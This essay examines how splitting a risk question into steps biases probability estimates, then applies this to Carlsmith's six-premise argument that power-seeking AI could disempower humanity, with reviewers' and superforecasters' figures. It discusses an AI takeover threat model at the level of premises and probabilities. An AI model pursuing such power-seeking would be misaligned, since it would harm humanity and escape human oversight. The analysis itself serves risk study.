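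One explanation is that people take a researcher's question about an outcome as a hint that the outcome isn't too far-fetched. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this by asking medical students about only two outcomes. Half estimated the chance that the man would survive his stay in hospital, and the other half estimated the chance that he would die there. Their averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If asking about an outcome were enough to inflate its estimate, the total should have been well over 100%. In another test, people took the last digit of their phone number and estimated what percentage of couples have that many children. Nobody could have mistaken the digit for a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

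The effect can also come from memory. Physicians at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain and gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above", which got 50%. Others saw the same list with three more diagnoses added. Those three and "none of the above" together got 69%, although they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% on the shorter list and 16% on the longer one. The physicians knew that their answers had to total 100%, so a check for coherence would have found nothing wrong with either group's figures.

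An estimator who divides a catastrophe by cause or by decade is therefore likely to get a higher total than she gives directly, which makes the decomposition gap negative. In two experiments on forecasts of terrorism, undergraduates judged the chance of any attack, of an attack by Al Qaeda, and of an attack by people unconnected with it. The estimates for the two kinds of attack added up to an average of 2.4 times the estimate for any attack. This doesn't show which figure was more accurate. Listing the causes may remind people of real dangers, or it may make remote ones too vivid.

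Unpacking does not always raise an estimate. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) report six studies in which it often lowered the estimate, especially when people already had the details in mind. They argue that a longer description is harder to process, and that people take this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski varied how typical the named examples were and also got results that contradict support theory. A list of familiar causes may therefore be of little help to an expert who would have thought of them anyway.

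### The pull towards equal shares

The number of categories matters as well as their wording. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities drift towards an equal split over whatever categories the question offers. They suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. A simple version of this is a weighted average, where n is the number of categories and w is the strength of the pull:

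stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × (1/n)

Suppose an estimator has a pull of 10% and believes, in all three cases below, that a catastrophe has a 4% chance. If the choice is between "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", she says 8.6%. If "catastrophe" is one of ten possible futures on a list, she says 4.6%. If the list has five kinds of catastrophe and one entry for everything else, her answers for the five add up to 11.9%.

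The size of the pull varies. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of an earlier experiment by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, supports the effect but finds it more dependent on context than its authors had expected. These studies therefore don't provide a fixed value of w for correcting a catastrophe estimate.

### Judging several conditions at once

People tend to overestimate the probability of an event that needs several things to happen when they judge it as a whole. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people a choice between two gambles, one that depended on a single event and one that depended on a series of them. For example, if 90% of the marbles in a bag are red and the player puts each marble back after drawing it, the chance of drawing seven red marbles in a row is 48%. That is slightly worse than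 the 50% chance of drawing one red marble from a bag that is half red, but a player who starts from 90% and doesn't adjust down far enough will prefer the seven draws.

Bar-Hillel's subjects chose as this explanation predicts, treating the probability of the compound event as closer to that of its components than it really was. The same habit makes people underestimate events that need only one of several things to happen. If 10% of the marbles are red, the chance of at least one red marble in seven draws is 52%, but a player who starts from 10% will think it lower. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very commonly rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone, though it can never be. Their answers suggested that they were averaging the two probabilities.

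Psychologists have also compared direct estimates with products. They told people that a person "rarely" or "usually" has some attribute, then asked for the probability of each of two attributes, and then of both together. People's direct estimates for both together were close to the product of their two separate estimates, but consistently higher. Part of this positive decomposition gap could be legitimate, because people may have thought that the attributes tend to go together.

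Bar-Hillel's result is another reason to suspect the direct estimate, and not only the product, when a gap is positive. This explanation applies best when the estimator sees the whole scenario and each step is plausible on its own. A bare question such as "How likely is an AI catastrophe?" includes no steps, so she may instead overlook ways a catastrophe could happen. Her direct estimate could therefore be too high or too low, depending partly on how much of the scenario the question includes.

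In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) varied whether the events were repeated or unique, whether one caused another, and how people gave their answers. She concluded that people use different strategies in different situations.

### What random noise can do

The best-known error of this kind involves "Linda", an invented woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. More than 85% of people in a 1983 study by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description can't be more probable. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how well Linda fits each description, and she fits the longer one better.

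Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, argue that people reason by the rules of probability but with random errors. In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event by recalling a sample of past episodes and counting those in which it happened. With some small probability d, she misreads an episode and counts a miss as a hit or a hit as a miss. If the true probability is P, her estimate will on average be

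average estimate = (1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d) × P + d

The errors don't cancel out, because when an event is rare, she has many more misses than hits to misread. With P at 4% and d at 5%, her average estimate is 8.6%, the same as in the example of the pull towards equal shares. For a yes-or-no question, misreading 5% of episodes has exactly the same effect as a 10% pull towards 50%.

The estimates for "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" also vary from one attempt to the next. When their true probabilities are close, the longer description will sometimes get the higher estimate by chance. This variation alone can't produce an error rate above 50%, so Costello and Watts had to extend their model to explain the higher rate in the Linda problem. A rival theory, that people take a weighted average of the two components, predicts an error rate of at least 50%, but for some pairs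 of events the rate is only 10%.

The model also predicts that some errors will cancel. In probability theory, the probabilities of A and of B add up to the same total as the probabilities of both and of at least one. The model's errors are the same size on each side, so people's answers should satisfy this rule on average even though each answer is biased. In experiments, they very nearly did. Costello and Watts acknowledge that the averaging theory predicts this too.

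The formula can be applied to whole chains of stages, on the assumption that an estimator answers each stage as a separate yes-or-no question and misreads 5% of episodes every time:

| True probabilities of the stages | True probability of the whole | Direct estimate | Product estimate | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 50%, 40%, 25% | 4% | 8.6% | 4.3% | 0.7 |
| Six stages at 90% | 53% | 53% | 40% | 0.5 |
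| Three stages at 10% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.3% | 3.0 |

The gap is positive in every row, but which estimate is more accurate varies. In the first row, the product is nearly right and the direct estimate is twice the true value. In the second, the direct estimate is right. In the third, both are too high, the direct estimate by much more.

The noise is random, but it shifts the average, so repeating the questions any number of times would not remove the gap, and it would look like persistent incoherence. An estimator can understand probability well and have no settled bias about the subject, and still keep giving a total that doesn't match her steps.

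### Direct and rebuilt forecasts compared

Few studies have tested whether direct estimates or estimates calculated from their parts are more accurate for real events. In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) asked 36 students to forecast events such as the pound falling below one dollar in the next two months. The students gave probabilities for single events, for one event given another, and directly for combinations of events. The researchers then calculated the probabilities of the combinations from the students' other answers and checked both sets of estimates against what happened.

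The rebuilt forecasts had no better *calibration* or *resolution* than the direct ones. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance happen. Resolution is how well forecasts separate the events that happened from those that did not. The researchers found very little difference in quality between direct forecasts for combinations and those for single events. They had expected the forecasts for combinations to be worse, since the usual argument for splitting a question is that the parts are easier to judge.

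Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, explain when splitting should help. Most people can work out that the chance of drawing an ace from a full pack is 4 in 52 and that the chance of then drawing a second is 3 in 51, but few could guess the chance of drawing both, about 0.45%. Splitting helps here because people know the parts and find only the arithmetic hard. But the students in the 1988 study may have thought about the events differently from how the researchers split them, in which case the parts would have been no easier to judge than the whole. Wright, Bolger and Rowe therefore recommend letting people divide a question in their own way.

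The 1988 study also found no significant correlation between how coherent the students were and how well calibrated they were. Collins, Mandel and colleagues reply in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that this experiment and its successors were too small. A study of 36 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.45 or stronger. Opposite errors also cancelled out in the measure of coherence but not in the measure of accuracy. Later studies did find a link. For instance, the top 2% of forecasters in a large geopolitical tournament were more coherent than the rest.

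This criticism mainly concerns the correlation. The comparison between direct and rebuilt forecasts still holds, but it comes from one small study of students and short-term events, so it is only weak evidence that neither method is better in general. None of the study's questions involved a chain of six or ten stages or a probability of one in a thousand, where the two methods would differ most.

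Of the 36 students, 29 were better calibrated with percentages than with odds, so an interviewer should ask for percentages and convert them to log-odds afterwards.

### Adjusting forecasts until they are coherent

If neither answer is reliably better, an analyst can try to use both. *Coherentization* adjusts a set of probabilities to obey the rules of probability while keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible. Suppose exactly one of four explanations is true, and someone gives them probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%. These add up to 120%, so the method subtracts five percentage points from each.

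Fifty British intelligence analysts read about an invented region with four tribes, two friendly and two hostile, and estimated how likely a detained man was to belong to each. They knew the size of each tribe and how common twelve features were among its members, such as speaking a certain language. Half of them used a standard intelligence method, the "analysis of competing hypotheses", in which analysts score each piece of evidence against each explanation. Their probabilities for the four tribes added up to 177% on average, against 154% for those who worked as they liked, though a difference of that size could have been chance. When the same analysts judged only whether the man was friendly or hostile, their two probabilities added up to nearly 100%. The unpacking effect therefore appears within one person's answers as well as between groups.

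Coherentization cut the analysts' average error by 35%, from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all fifty analysts reduced it to 9. But when the researchers replaced the analysts' answers with random numbers, coherentization cut the average error from 33 points to 21, almost exactly the same proportion. Much of the benefit came from removing an obvious excess, which requires no knowledge of the tribes. The correct answers were also calculated from the figures in the task using the rules of probability, so making the answers more coherent was bound to help.

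Some researchers also give more weight to the more coherent members of a group. This did not help with the intelligence analysts, but Collins and colleagues found that it can improve accuracy on both general-knowledge questions and statistical problems. They also found that coherence on one task was a poor guide to accuracy on another, so passing a coherence test on everyday questions is weak evidence that an expert judges catastrophes well.

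Coherentization is guaranteed to reduce the error when the rules involve only adding and subtracting, as with the four tribes, but not when they include the chain rule, which multiplies the stages. The estimator from the opening example gave 10% for the total directly, 80%, 50%, 40% and 25% for the stages, and 1% for the side routes. The nearest coherent figures are roughly 7.6% for the total and 3.4% for the side routes, with no stage moving by more than half a point. The method more than triples the side-route estimate because adding a point there raises the total by a full point, while adding a point to any stage raises it by less than a fifth of a point. It would make the same adjustment whether or not she had underestimated the side routes.

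## Carlsmith's six premises, cut in different ways

Experiments on students and doctors don't settle how much splitting a question distorts an estimate of AI catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, published an argument in April 2021 that is more useful for studying this. A dozen reviewers have responded with their own probabilities, and both Carlsmith and one of his critics have worked through the argument in more than one form.

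Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal. AI systems that plan well and have goals nobody intended could therefore try to gain power over people and keep it. He estimates the probability that this leads to an *existential catastrophe* by 2070, roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He worries about what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people.

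The argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
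| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. For instance, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or less capable systems might seek power. He leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that does what they want.

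In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He didn't publish new values for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones changed. Raising the first two to 100% would bring the estimate to 9.9%, the product of the other four. Doubling only premise 5, to 80%, would bring it to just over 10%.

In an essay the following year, Carlsmith wrote that he now gave less weight to his gut scepticism about AI catastrophe. He also discussed when people should expect to become more worried. A coherent estimator should never think it more than 50% likely that her probability will later double, but she can think she will probably become somewhat more worried if the danger depends on an early step that is likely to happen. On Carlsmith's original numbers, ignoring routes to catastrophe that bypass the premises, there was a 52% chance that the first two premises would come true and raise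 the risk to 9.9%, and a 48% chance that at least one would prove false and reduce the risk to zero.

### What Carlsmith says about his own method

The report acknowledges the main objections to multiplying the probabilities of the stages: people may update too little on the earlier premises being true, avoid assigning very high probabilities, and leave out routes to catastrophe that bypass some of the premises.

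Carlsmith adds that using fewer premises is also risky because it can hide how many things have to happen. Someone who goes straight from "AI systems cause a trillion dollars of damage" to "humanity loses control" may not stop to ask whether people would respond to the damage, so a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, makes a similar point about the low totals that Carlsmith's breakdown tends to produce. The totals could be low because the method is biased, or because an AI catastrophe really does require several separate things to go wrong. Sempere is uneasy about people who correct for the first possibility and ignore the second.

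When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the overall probability ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, a distance of 6.5 in log-odds. His central estimate also moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Differences of a few percentage points between versions of the argument are therefore well within the uncertainty he reports for a single version.

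### The shorter and the positive versions

An appendix to the report restates the argument with three premises. The first is unchanged at 65%. The second is that building safe APS systems is much harder than building dangerous but attractive ones, which Carlsmith puts at 35%. This is lower than the 40% in the longer version because the estimate no longer assumes strong incentives. The third, which merges the last three premises of the longer version, is that the dangerous systems disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. He gives this 20%. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%.

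The two versions give almost the same probability, but the shorter version's is slightly lower when it should be at least as high. Every future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, and the shorter version also includes some futures without strong incentives. Its probability should therefore be at least 5.1%, which would require a merged premise of at least 22.6% instead of 20%. Carlsmith gives nearly all his probabilities in multiples of 5%, so rounding can explain the difference, which is only 0.13 in log-odds.

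He also states both versions in positive form, as a list of ways in which things turn out fine. In the three-premise version, either APS systems are not feasible by 2070 (35%), or they are feasible but the safe ones are not much harder to build (65% of the remainder), or the dangerous ones don't cause a catastrophe (80% of what then remains):

35% + 65% × 65% + 65% × 35% × 80% = 95.45%

The six-premise version gives 94.9%. These figures must match the negative versions exactly, because each probability in the positive list is 100% minus the corresponding one in the negative list. The positive form could have revealed a problem only if Carlsmith had estimated its probabilities from scratch and got different ones.

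Even the match between the six-premise and three-premise estimates is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because Carlsmith deliberately tried to keep his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the six. He says the appendix probably does little to remove bias, though he found the cross-checking somewhat helpful. He also suggests that someone could expand the argument into many more premises, to bring out requirements left implicit in the six, but he doesn't attempt it.

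### Soares's three numbers

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises in the three-premise version, which multiply to 77%. He suspected that even this was too low, partly because it leaves out routes to catastrophe that the premises don't cover.

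Most of his reasons are about the world rather than arithmetic. He expects companies to feel forced to use systems that show clear signs of danger, so people could fail to make AI safe in the time available even if the task isn't extraordinarily hard. He also thinks few systems will be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone, so there may be no large warning. He expects people to waste any warning they do get, as he believes they wasted the one from the coronavirus pandemic.

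In replies published alongside the comments, Carlsmith is more hopeful on each point. He expects years of useful experience with weaker systems before the most dangerous ones arrive. He thinks that a system that killed 50 million people before being stopped could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation, and he points to the strong public reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents. But he has some sympathy for Soares's view that a trillion-dollar disaster and a total one would tend to go together, and is considering revising premise 5 to reflect it.

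Soares also objects to the method because someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability near 50%. An argument with n premises will then come out near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever it is about. That is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects this habit.

If so, Carlsmith's shorter version should have produced a clearly higher total than the longer one. Its total was slightly lower, because his average probability per premise (the geometric mean) fell from 61% with six premises to 36% with three. This counts against the simplest form of the accusation, but he may have chosen the three numbers to match a total that the six had already biased.

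A commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* adds that giving a premise a probability of 100% is no bolder than leaving it out. For example, nobody would object if an argument left out the premise that no exotic physical process has destroyed the universe in the meantime.

### Survival as the outcome that needs many things

Soares is unimpressed by the positive versions in Carlsmith's appendix, which list several ways to survive, any one of which is enough. With moderate probabilities, six such ways push the estimated chance of survival up towards 63 in 64. Multiplying moderate probabilities for six steps to catastrophe creates the same bias towards survival. He wants to see a version in which several things must all go right for humanity to survive.

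In Soares's example, survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, AI safety turning out to be fairly easy, and researchers taking the problem seriously and handling it competently. Someone might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stresses that these are not his own numbers. The example shows that giving each step a moderate probability can produce a low probability of catastrophe or a high one, depending on whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that requires every step.

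Carlsmith replied that the result depends mainly on whether survival requires all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than twenty years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. The 22.5% figure omits these other ways to survive, just as multiplying the probabilities of the steps towards catastrophe omits other ways catastrophe could happen.

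If survival is certain when all three requirements are met, the law of total probability gives the chance of survival that each overall estimate implies when at least one requirement fails. Carlsmith's overall survival chance of about 95% implies a 93% chance in those futures, while Soares's 23% implies only 1%. The chain of requirements therefore does little to settle the disagreement, which depends almost entirely on how likely humanity is to survive if a requirement fails.

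### Carlsmith's defence of dividing the argument

Carlsmith thinks some claims really do have many separate parts, and that a good breakdown shows how many. His extreme example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning during a shark attack. Anyone assessing it should multiply several small probabilities. The skill is to divide an argument where it naturally divides, without adding unnecessary premises. In his view, the case for AI catastrophe has at least two natural parts, that the AI arrives and that it kills or disempowers everyone. He thinks three premises are too few for anyone to accuse him of padding the argument.

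If one underlying factor drives several premises, Carlsmith would make that factor a premise itself. Silver's forecast, for example, could have started with whether Trump was a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith had trouble finding such a factor for AI. How hard it is to make AI safe seems to have little to do with how soon it arrives or how well governments respond. His best candidates included very rapid progress, general societal incompetence, and Yudkowsky being right about most things.

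He also doubted that side routes make up half the risk. Almost any catastrophe of this kind would do a trillion dollars of damage and disempower humanity, so premises 4 to 6 exclude little. The main exceptions are futures in which the incentives are weak, or safe AI is easy to build but people fail anyway. If such cases are less than half of the total, the full estimate is less than twice the product of the premises, which puts it below about 10% on his 2021 numbers.

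One of Carlsmith's replies contains another way to divide the question, into whether AI of human-level generality will arrive by 2070 and how likely it is that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about what follows. Carlsmith gives no number for the second step, but the published figures limit it. Soares's last two premises imply a 90% chance of catastrophe once APS systems are feasible. With Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility, a 10% chance that this outlook is correct contributes 65% × 10% × 90%, or 5.9%, which is already more than his whole product. His 5.1% is coherent only if he gives the outlook less than about a 9% chance. An interviewer who asked him for that number separately would have made a more demanding check than changing the number of premises.

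### Lifland's safe states

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, thinks its framing, which focuses on how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, makes the risk look too small. He would start with the conditions under which people could be confident they were safe, and ask how likely they are to reach them. Players of strategy board games often think this way, aiming for a position from which they will probably win. A safe position might be one where the leading developers have agreed to slow down and well-behaved AI systems prevent anyone from building dangerous ones.

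The difference matters most when many groups can build the technology. Safety requires that no group ever uses a system that takes over, but a reader of Carlsmith's premises may picture one company with one system and judge that it will probably be careful. If twenty groups each independently had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 64%. Bar-Hillel's experiments with marbles showed that people tend to underestimate how likely an event is when it needs only one of many things to happen, so a high probability can seem overconfident here even when it is correct.

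Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach a state in which nobody deploys such systems, and that his report could have emphasised this more. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future in general would raise too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse safe AI. Lifland answered that one can ask which states are stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal.

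Lifland put the six premises at 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He gave about 35–40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI, which includes kinds of catastrophe that the six premises don't cover. His review doesn't include an estimate built up from safe states, the framing he preferred, so it's unclear how much that framing would have changed his answer.

### How much of the distance is belief

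Soares also tried the six-premise version, because he suspected that it would give him a lower total. Choosing numbers quickly, to the nearest five points, he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. With Carlsmith's appendix, this makes it possible to compare two people and two carvings:

| | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Six premises | 5.1% | 69% |
| Three premises | 4.6% | 77% |

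Carlsmith's 5.1% and Soares's 77% differ by 4.1 in log-odds. Replacing Carlsmith's estimates for the six premises with Soares's accounts for 3.7 of that, and Soares's move from six premises to three accounts for the other 0.4. If the order is reversed, moving Carlsmith to three premises slightly widens the gap, and switching to Soares's estimates then accounts for more than the whole original difference. On these figures, how the argument is divided into premises explains at most a tenth of the disagreement.

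Even that tenth may come from rounding. Soares gave 100% to strong incentives, so removing that premise should not have changed his answer on the difficulty of safe AI, but the answer rose from 90% to 95%. An unrounded figure of 92.5% could have produced both. If he rounded all his numbers to the nearest five points, his two totals could have been identical before rounding.

In the six-premise version, Soares and Carlsmith disagree most about premises 3 and 5, which concern whether safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI and whether people can contain a disaster once it has begun. Soares's product is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and these two premises account for nearly two-thirds of that ratio on a logarithmic scale. Putting Soares's values for them into Carlsmith's chain raises the total from 5% to 27%. The two men's longest exchanges are also about these premises.

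This comparison has a serious weakness, because it treats every disagreement between two people answering the same questions as a difference in belief, when the questions may have influenced them differently. If a list of six premises leads a cautious person to say 40% where her evidence supports 70%, but has no effect on someone who is willing to say 95%, the table will count her error as a difference in belief. Each man also knew his first set of answers when he gave the second. And Soares says that he used his own concept of dangerous AI in place of Carlsmith's, so he and Carlsmith were not estimating exactly the same event.

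### The other reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report, and twelve of them, including Soares and Lifland, agreed to make their reviews public. Eleven gave enough numbers to compare. Columns 1 to 6 of the table are the premises, and the last column is the overall probability each person reported. The row for Soares uses his quick six-premise answers.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Reported total |
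|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
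| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 1.7% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

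All these people used the same six premises, yet their totals ranged from 0.00002% to 69%. This is strong evidence that people disagree widely about the risk for reasons other than how they divide it. The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest total, has written at length about some of his reasons, which rearranging the premises would not change. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he accepts that power would be useful for many goals but denies that AI systems would therefore do anything to get it. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it because he also cares about other people and the law.

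But Thorstad's total is hard to defend as a final estimate even if his argument is good. Suppose he allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance that Soares's outlook was right and the risk was 69%. That alone would contribute 0.07%, about 3,000 times his product. Someone who gives premise 3 only a 0.1% chance should also conclude, when she imagines it coming true, that she has misunderstood something important. It would then be strange for her to give only a 0.5% chance to humanity being disempowered after AI systems had also caused a trillion dollars of damage.

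The reported totals are much less useful for checking consistency than they appear, because the reviewers seem to have calculated them by multiplying their answers. Totals calculated that way always match the answers, and nearly all of the reported ones equal the product, apart from rounding.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, is the most informative exception, because he later described what he would have expected. In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he explained that his 0.4% was the figure his answers implied. He was surprised that it was so small, and would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. If that means 2%, his decomposition gap is 1.6, and his direct odds were about five times the rebuilt ones. He thought the number of premises might have biased his answer downwards, even if the argument does need many things to be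 true, and Carlsmith agreed that this was possible.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, gave a total of 65%, although his probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, a gap of 0.9 in log-odds. He explained in the same discussion that his real view was more pessimistic than the product, for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. His 65% therefore partly corrects for the suspected bias and can't also be evidence that the bias exists. Garfinkel's figure doesn't have this problem, but he recalled it only after seeing the product.

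Reading the report first may also have moved the reviewers' estimates towards Carlsmith's. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* told them to read it before answering questions, some of which asked for rough probabilities. Four of the ten reviewers other than Soares in the table gave premise 2 the same 80% as Carlsmith, and Leopold Aschenbrenner matched Carlsmith on three premises in a row. These matches could reflect genuine agreement or a shared liking for round numbers, but they could also mean that the reviewers' independent views were further apart than the table suggests.

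Judging by the public figures, most of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from different answers to the same questions. The figures can't show how much each person's answers would have changed with different questions. To measure that, Open Philanthropy would have had to ask reviewers for a direct estimate before they saw the premises, then randomly assign each reviewer the six-premise or three-premise version. It did neither, though the superforecasters who later reviewed the report also answered a question about the multiple-stage fallacy.

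## Superforecasters asked for the steps and for the total

In September 2022, twenty-one *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises. Ten of them were also AI experts. The forecasting company Good Judgment ran the project under a $231,000 contract from Open Philanthropy. The forecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers. Other superforecasters also added forecasts there. Forecasters made final revisions in May 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

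*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the median answers from both rounds. The last three columns compare the product of the six medians with the median of the forecasters' stated totals.

| Round | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to make safe | 4. Major damage | 5. Humanity loses power | 6. Counts as catastrophe | Product of medians | Median stated total | Gap in log-odds |
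|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 67.5% | 85% | 50% | 30% | 13.5% | 76.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% | −1.1 |
| May 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% | +1.6 |

In May, the stated total was about five times the product, as someone worried about the multiple-stage fallacy would expect. But in September it was a third of the product. A habit of setting stage probabilities too low can't explain a product that is too high, so at least one of these gaps must have another cause.

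The medians show where the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith. In May they gave the first three premises a 42% chance of all coming true, twice his 21%. But they gave the last three only a 0.5% chance, given the first three, compared with his 25%. Carlsmith revised his estimate only slightly. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven.

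### Why medians do not multiply

Three coherent forecasters can produce a large gap as a group. Suppose each gives probabilities for two stages and multiplies them correctly:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Forecaster C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

The medians for the stages multiply to 25%, but the median of the three forecasters' products is 9%. Forecaster C has the middle answer at each stage and the highest answer for the whole. The group appears to have a gap of −1.2, even though no forecaster has made a mistake.

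The gap can also be positive. If the three pairs of answers are 90% and 30%, 30% and 90%, and 30% and 30%, the stage medians multiply to 9%, while the median product is 27%. The first two forecasters each give 90% to a different stage, so the median for both stages is 30%.

The September answers show how large this effect can be. Seventeen of the superforecasters gave a single set of numbers for all six premises and a number for the total. Multiplying each person's answers and then taking the median of the products gives 0.2%. Taking the median for each premise first and then multiplying gives 1.2%. The order of the two operations accounts for the entire factor of five, which is as large as the discrepancy in the May figures.

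Geometric means do multiply correctly, but a single answer of zero makes the product zero, and one superforecaster answered 0.0% for premise 5. It is better to calculate each forecaster's gap and then take the median.

### Gaps in individual answers

For thirteen of the seventeen, the stated total matches the product of the premises, or nearly does. The median individual gap is therefore about zero. As with Carlsmith's earlier reviewers, this is weak evidence of coherence, because they probably got the total by multiplying. The other four had gaps too large for rounding:

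| Forecaster | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Premise 6 | Product of all six | Stated total | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 7% | 5% | 6% | 0.007% | 5% | 6.6 |
| AI expert 9 | 40% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% | 15% | 3.8 |
| Non-expert 1 | 50% | 20% | 98% | 2.8% | 5% | 0.6 |
| Non-expert 6 | 100% | 20% | 99% | 16% | 12% | −0.3 |

AI expert 4 gave a total probability of 5%, which is 700 times the product of the probabilities they gave for the six premises. Those probabilities imply only a 2.4% chance that the first four premises all come true, so the chance that all six do cannot be 5%. The 5% could include routes to catastrophe that don't require all six premises, but those routes would then have to make up nearly all of it.

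A simpler explanation is that this forecaster didn't condition the later answers on the earlier premises. The answers of 7% for major damage, 5% for humanity losing power and 6% for catastrophe would fit a total of 5% quite well if they were unconditional probabilities of each event happening by 2070. AI expert 9's answers follow the same pattern. If the answer to premise 6 is an estimate for the whole scenario, the two gaps shrink from 6.6 and 3.8 to about −0.2 and 0.5. Both forecasters would then have misread the questions, and their direct estimates would be closer to their real views than the products of their step-by-step answers are.

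Other answers suggest similar confusion. Carlsmith's table lists one non-expert's total as "20% or around 0%". This forecaster also gave 20% for premise 6, and their six answers multiply to 0.0002%, so 20% is probably the chance of a catastrophe given the earlier premises and "around 0%" the chance overall. Carlsmith also replaced several of another forecaster's 0.01% entries because the written review seemed to call for different answers.

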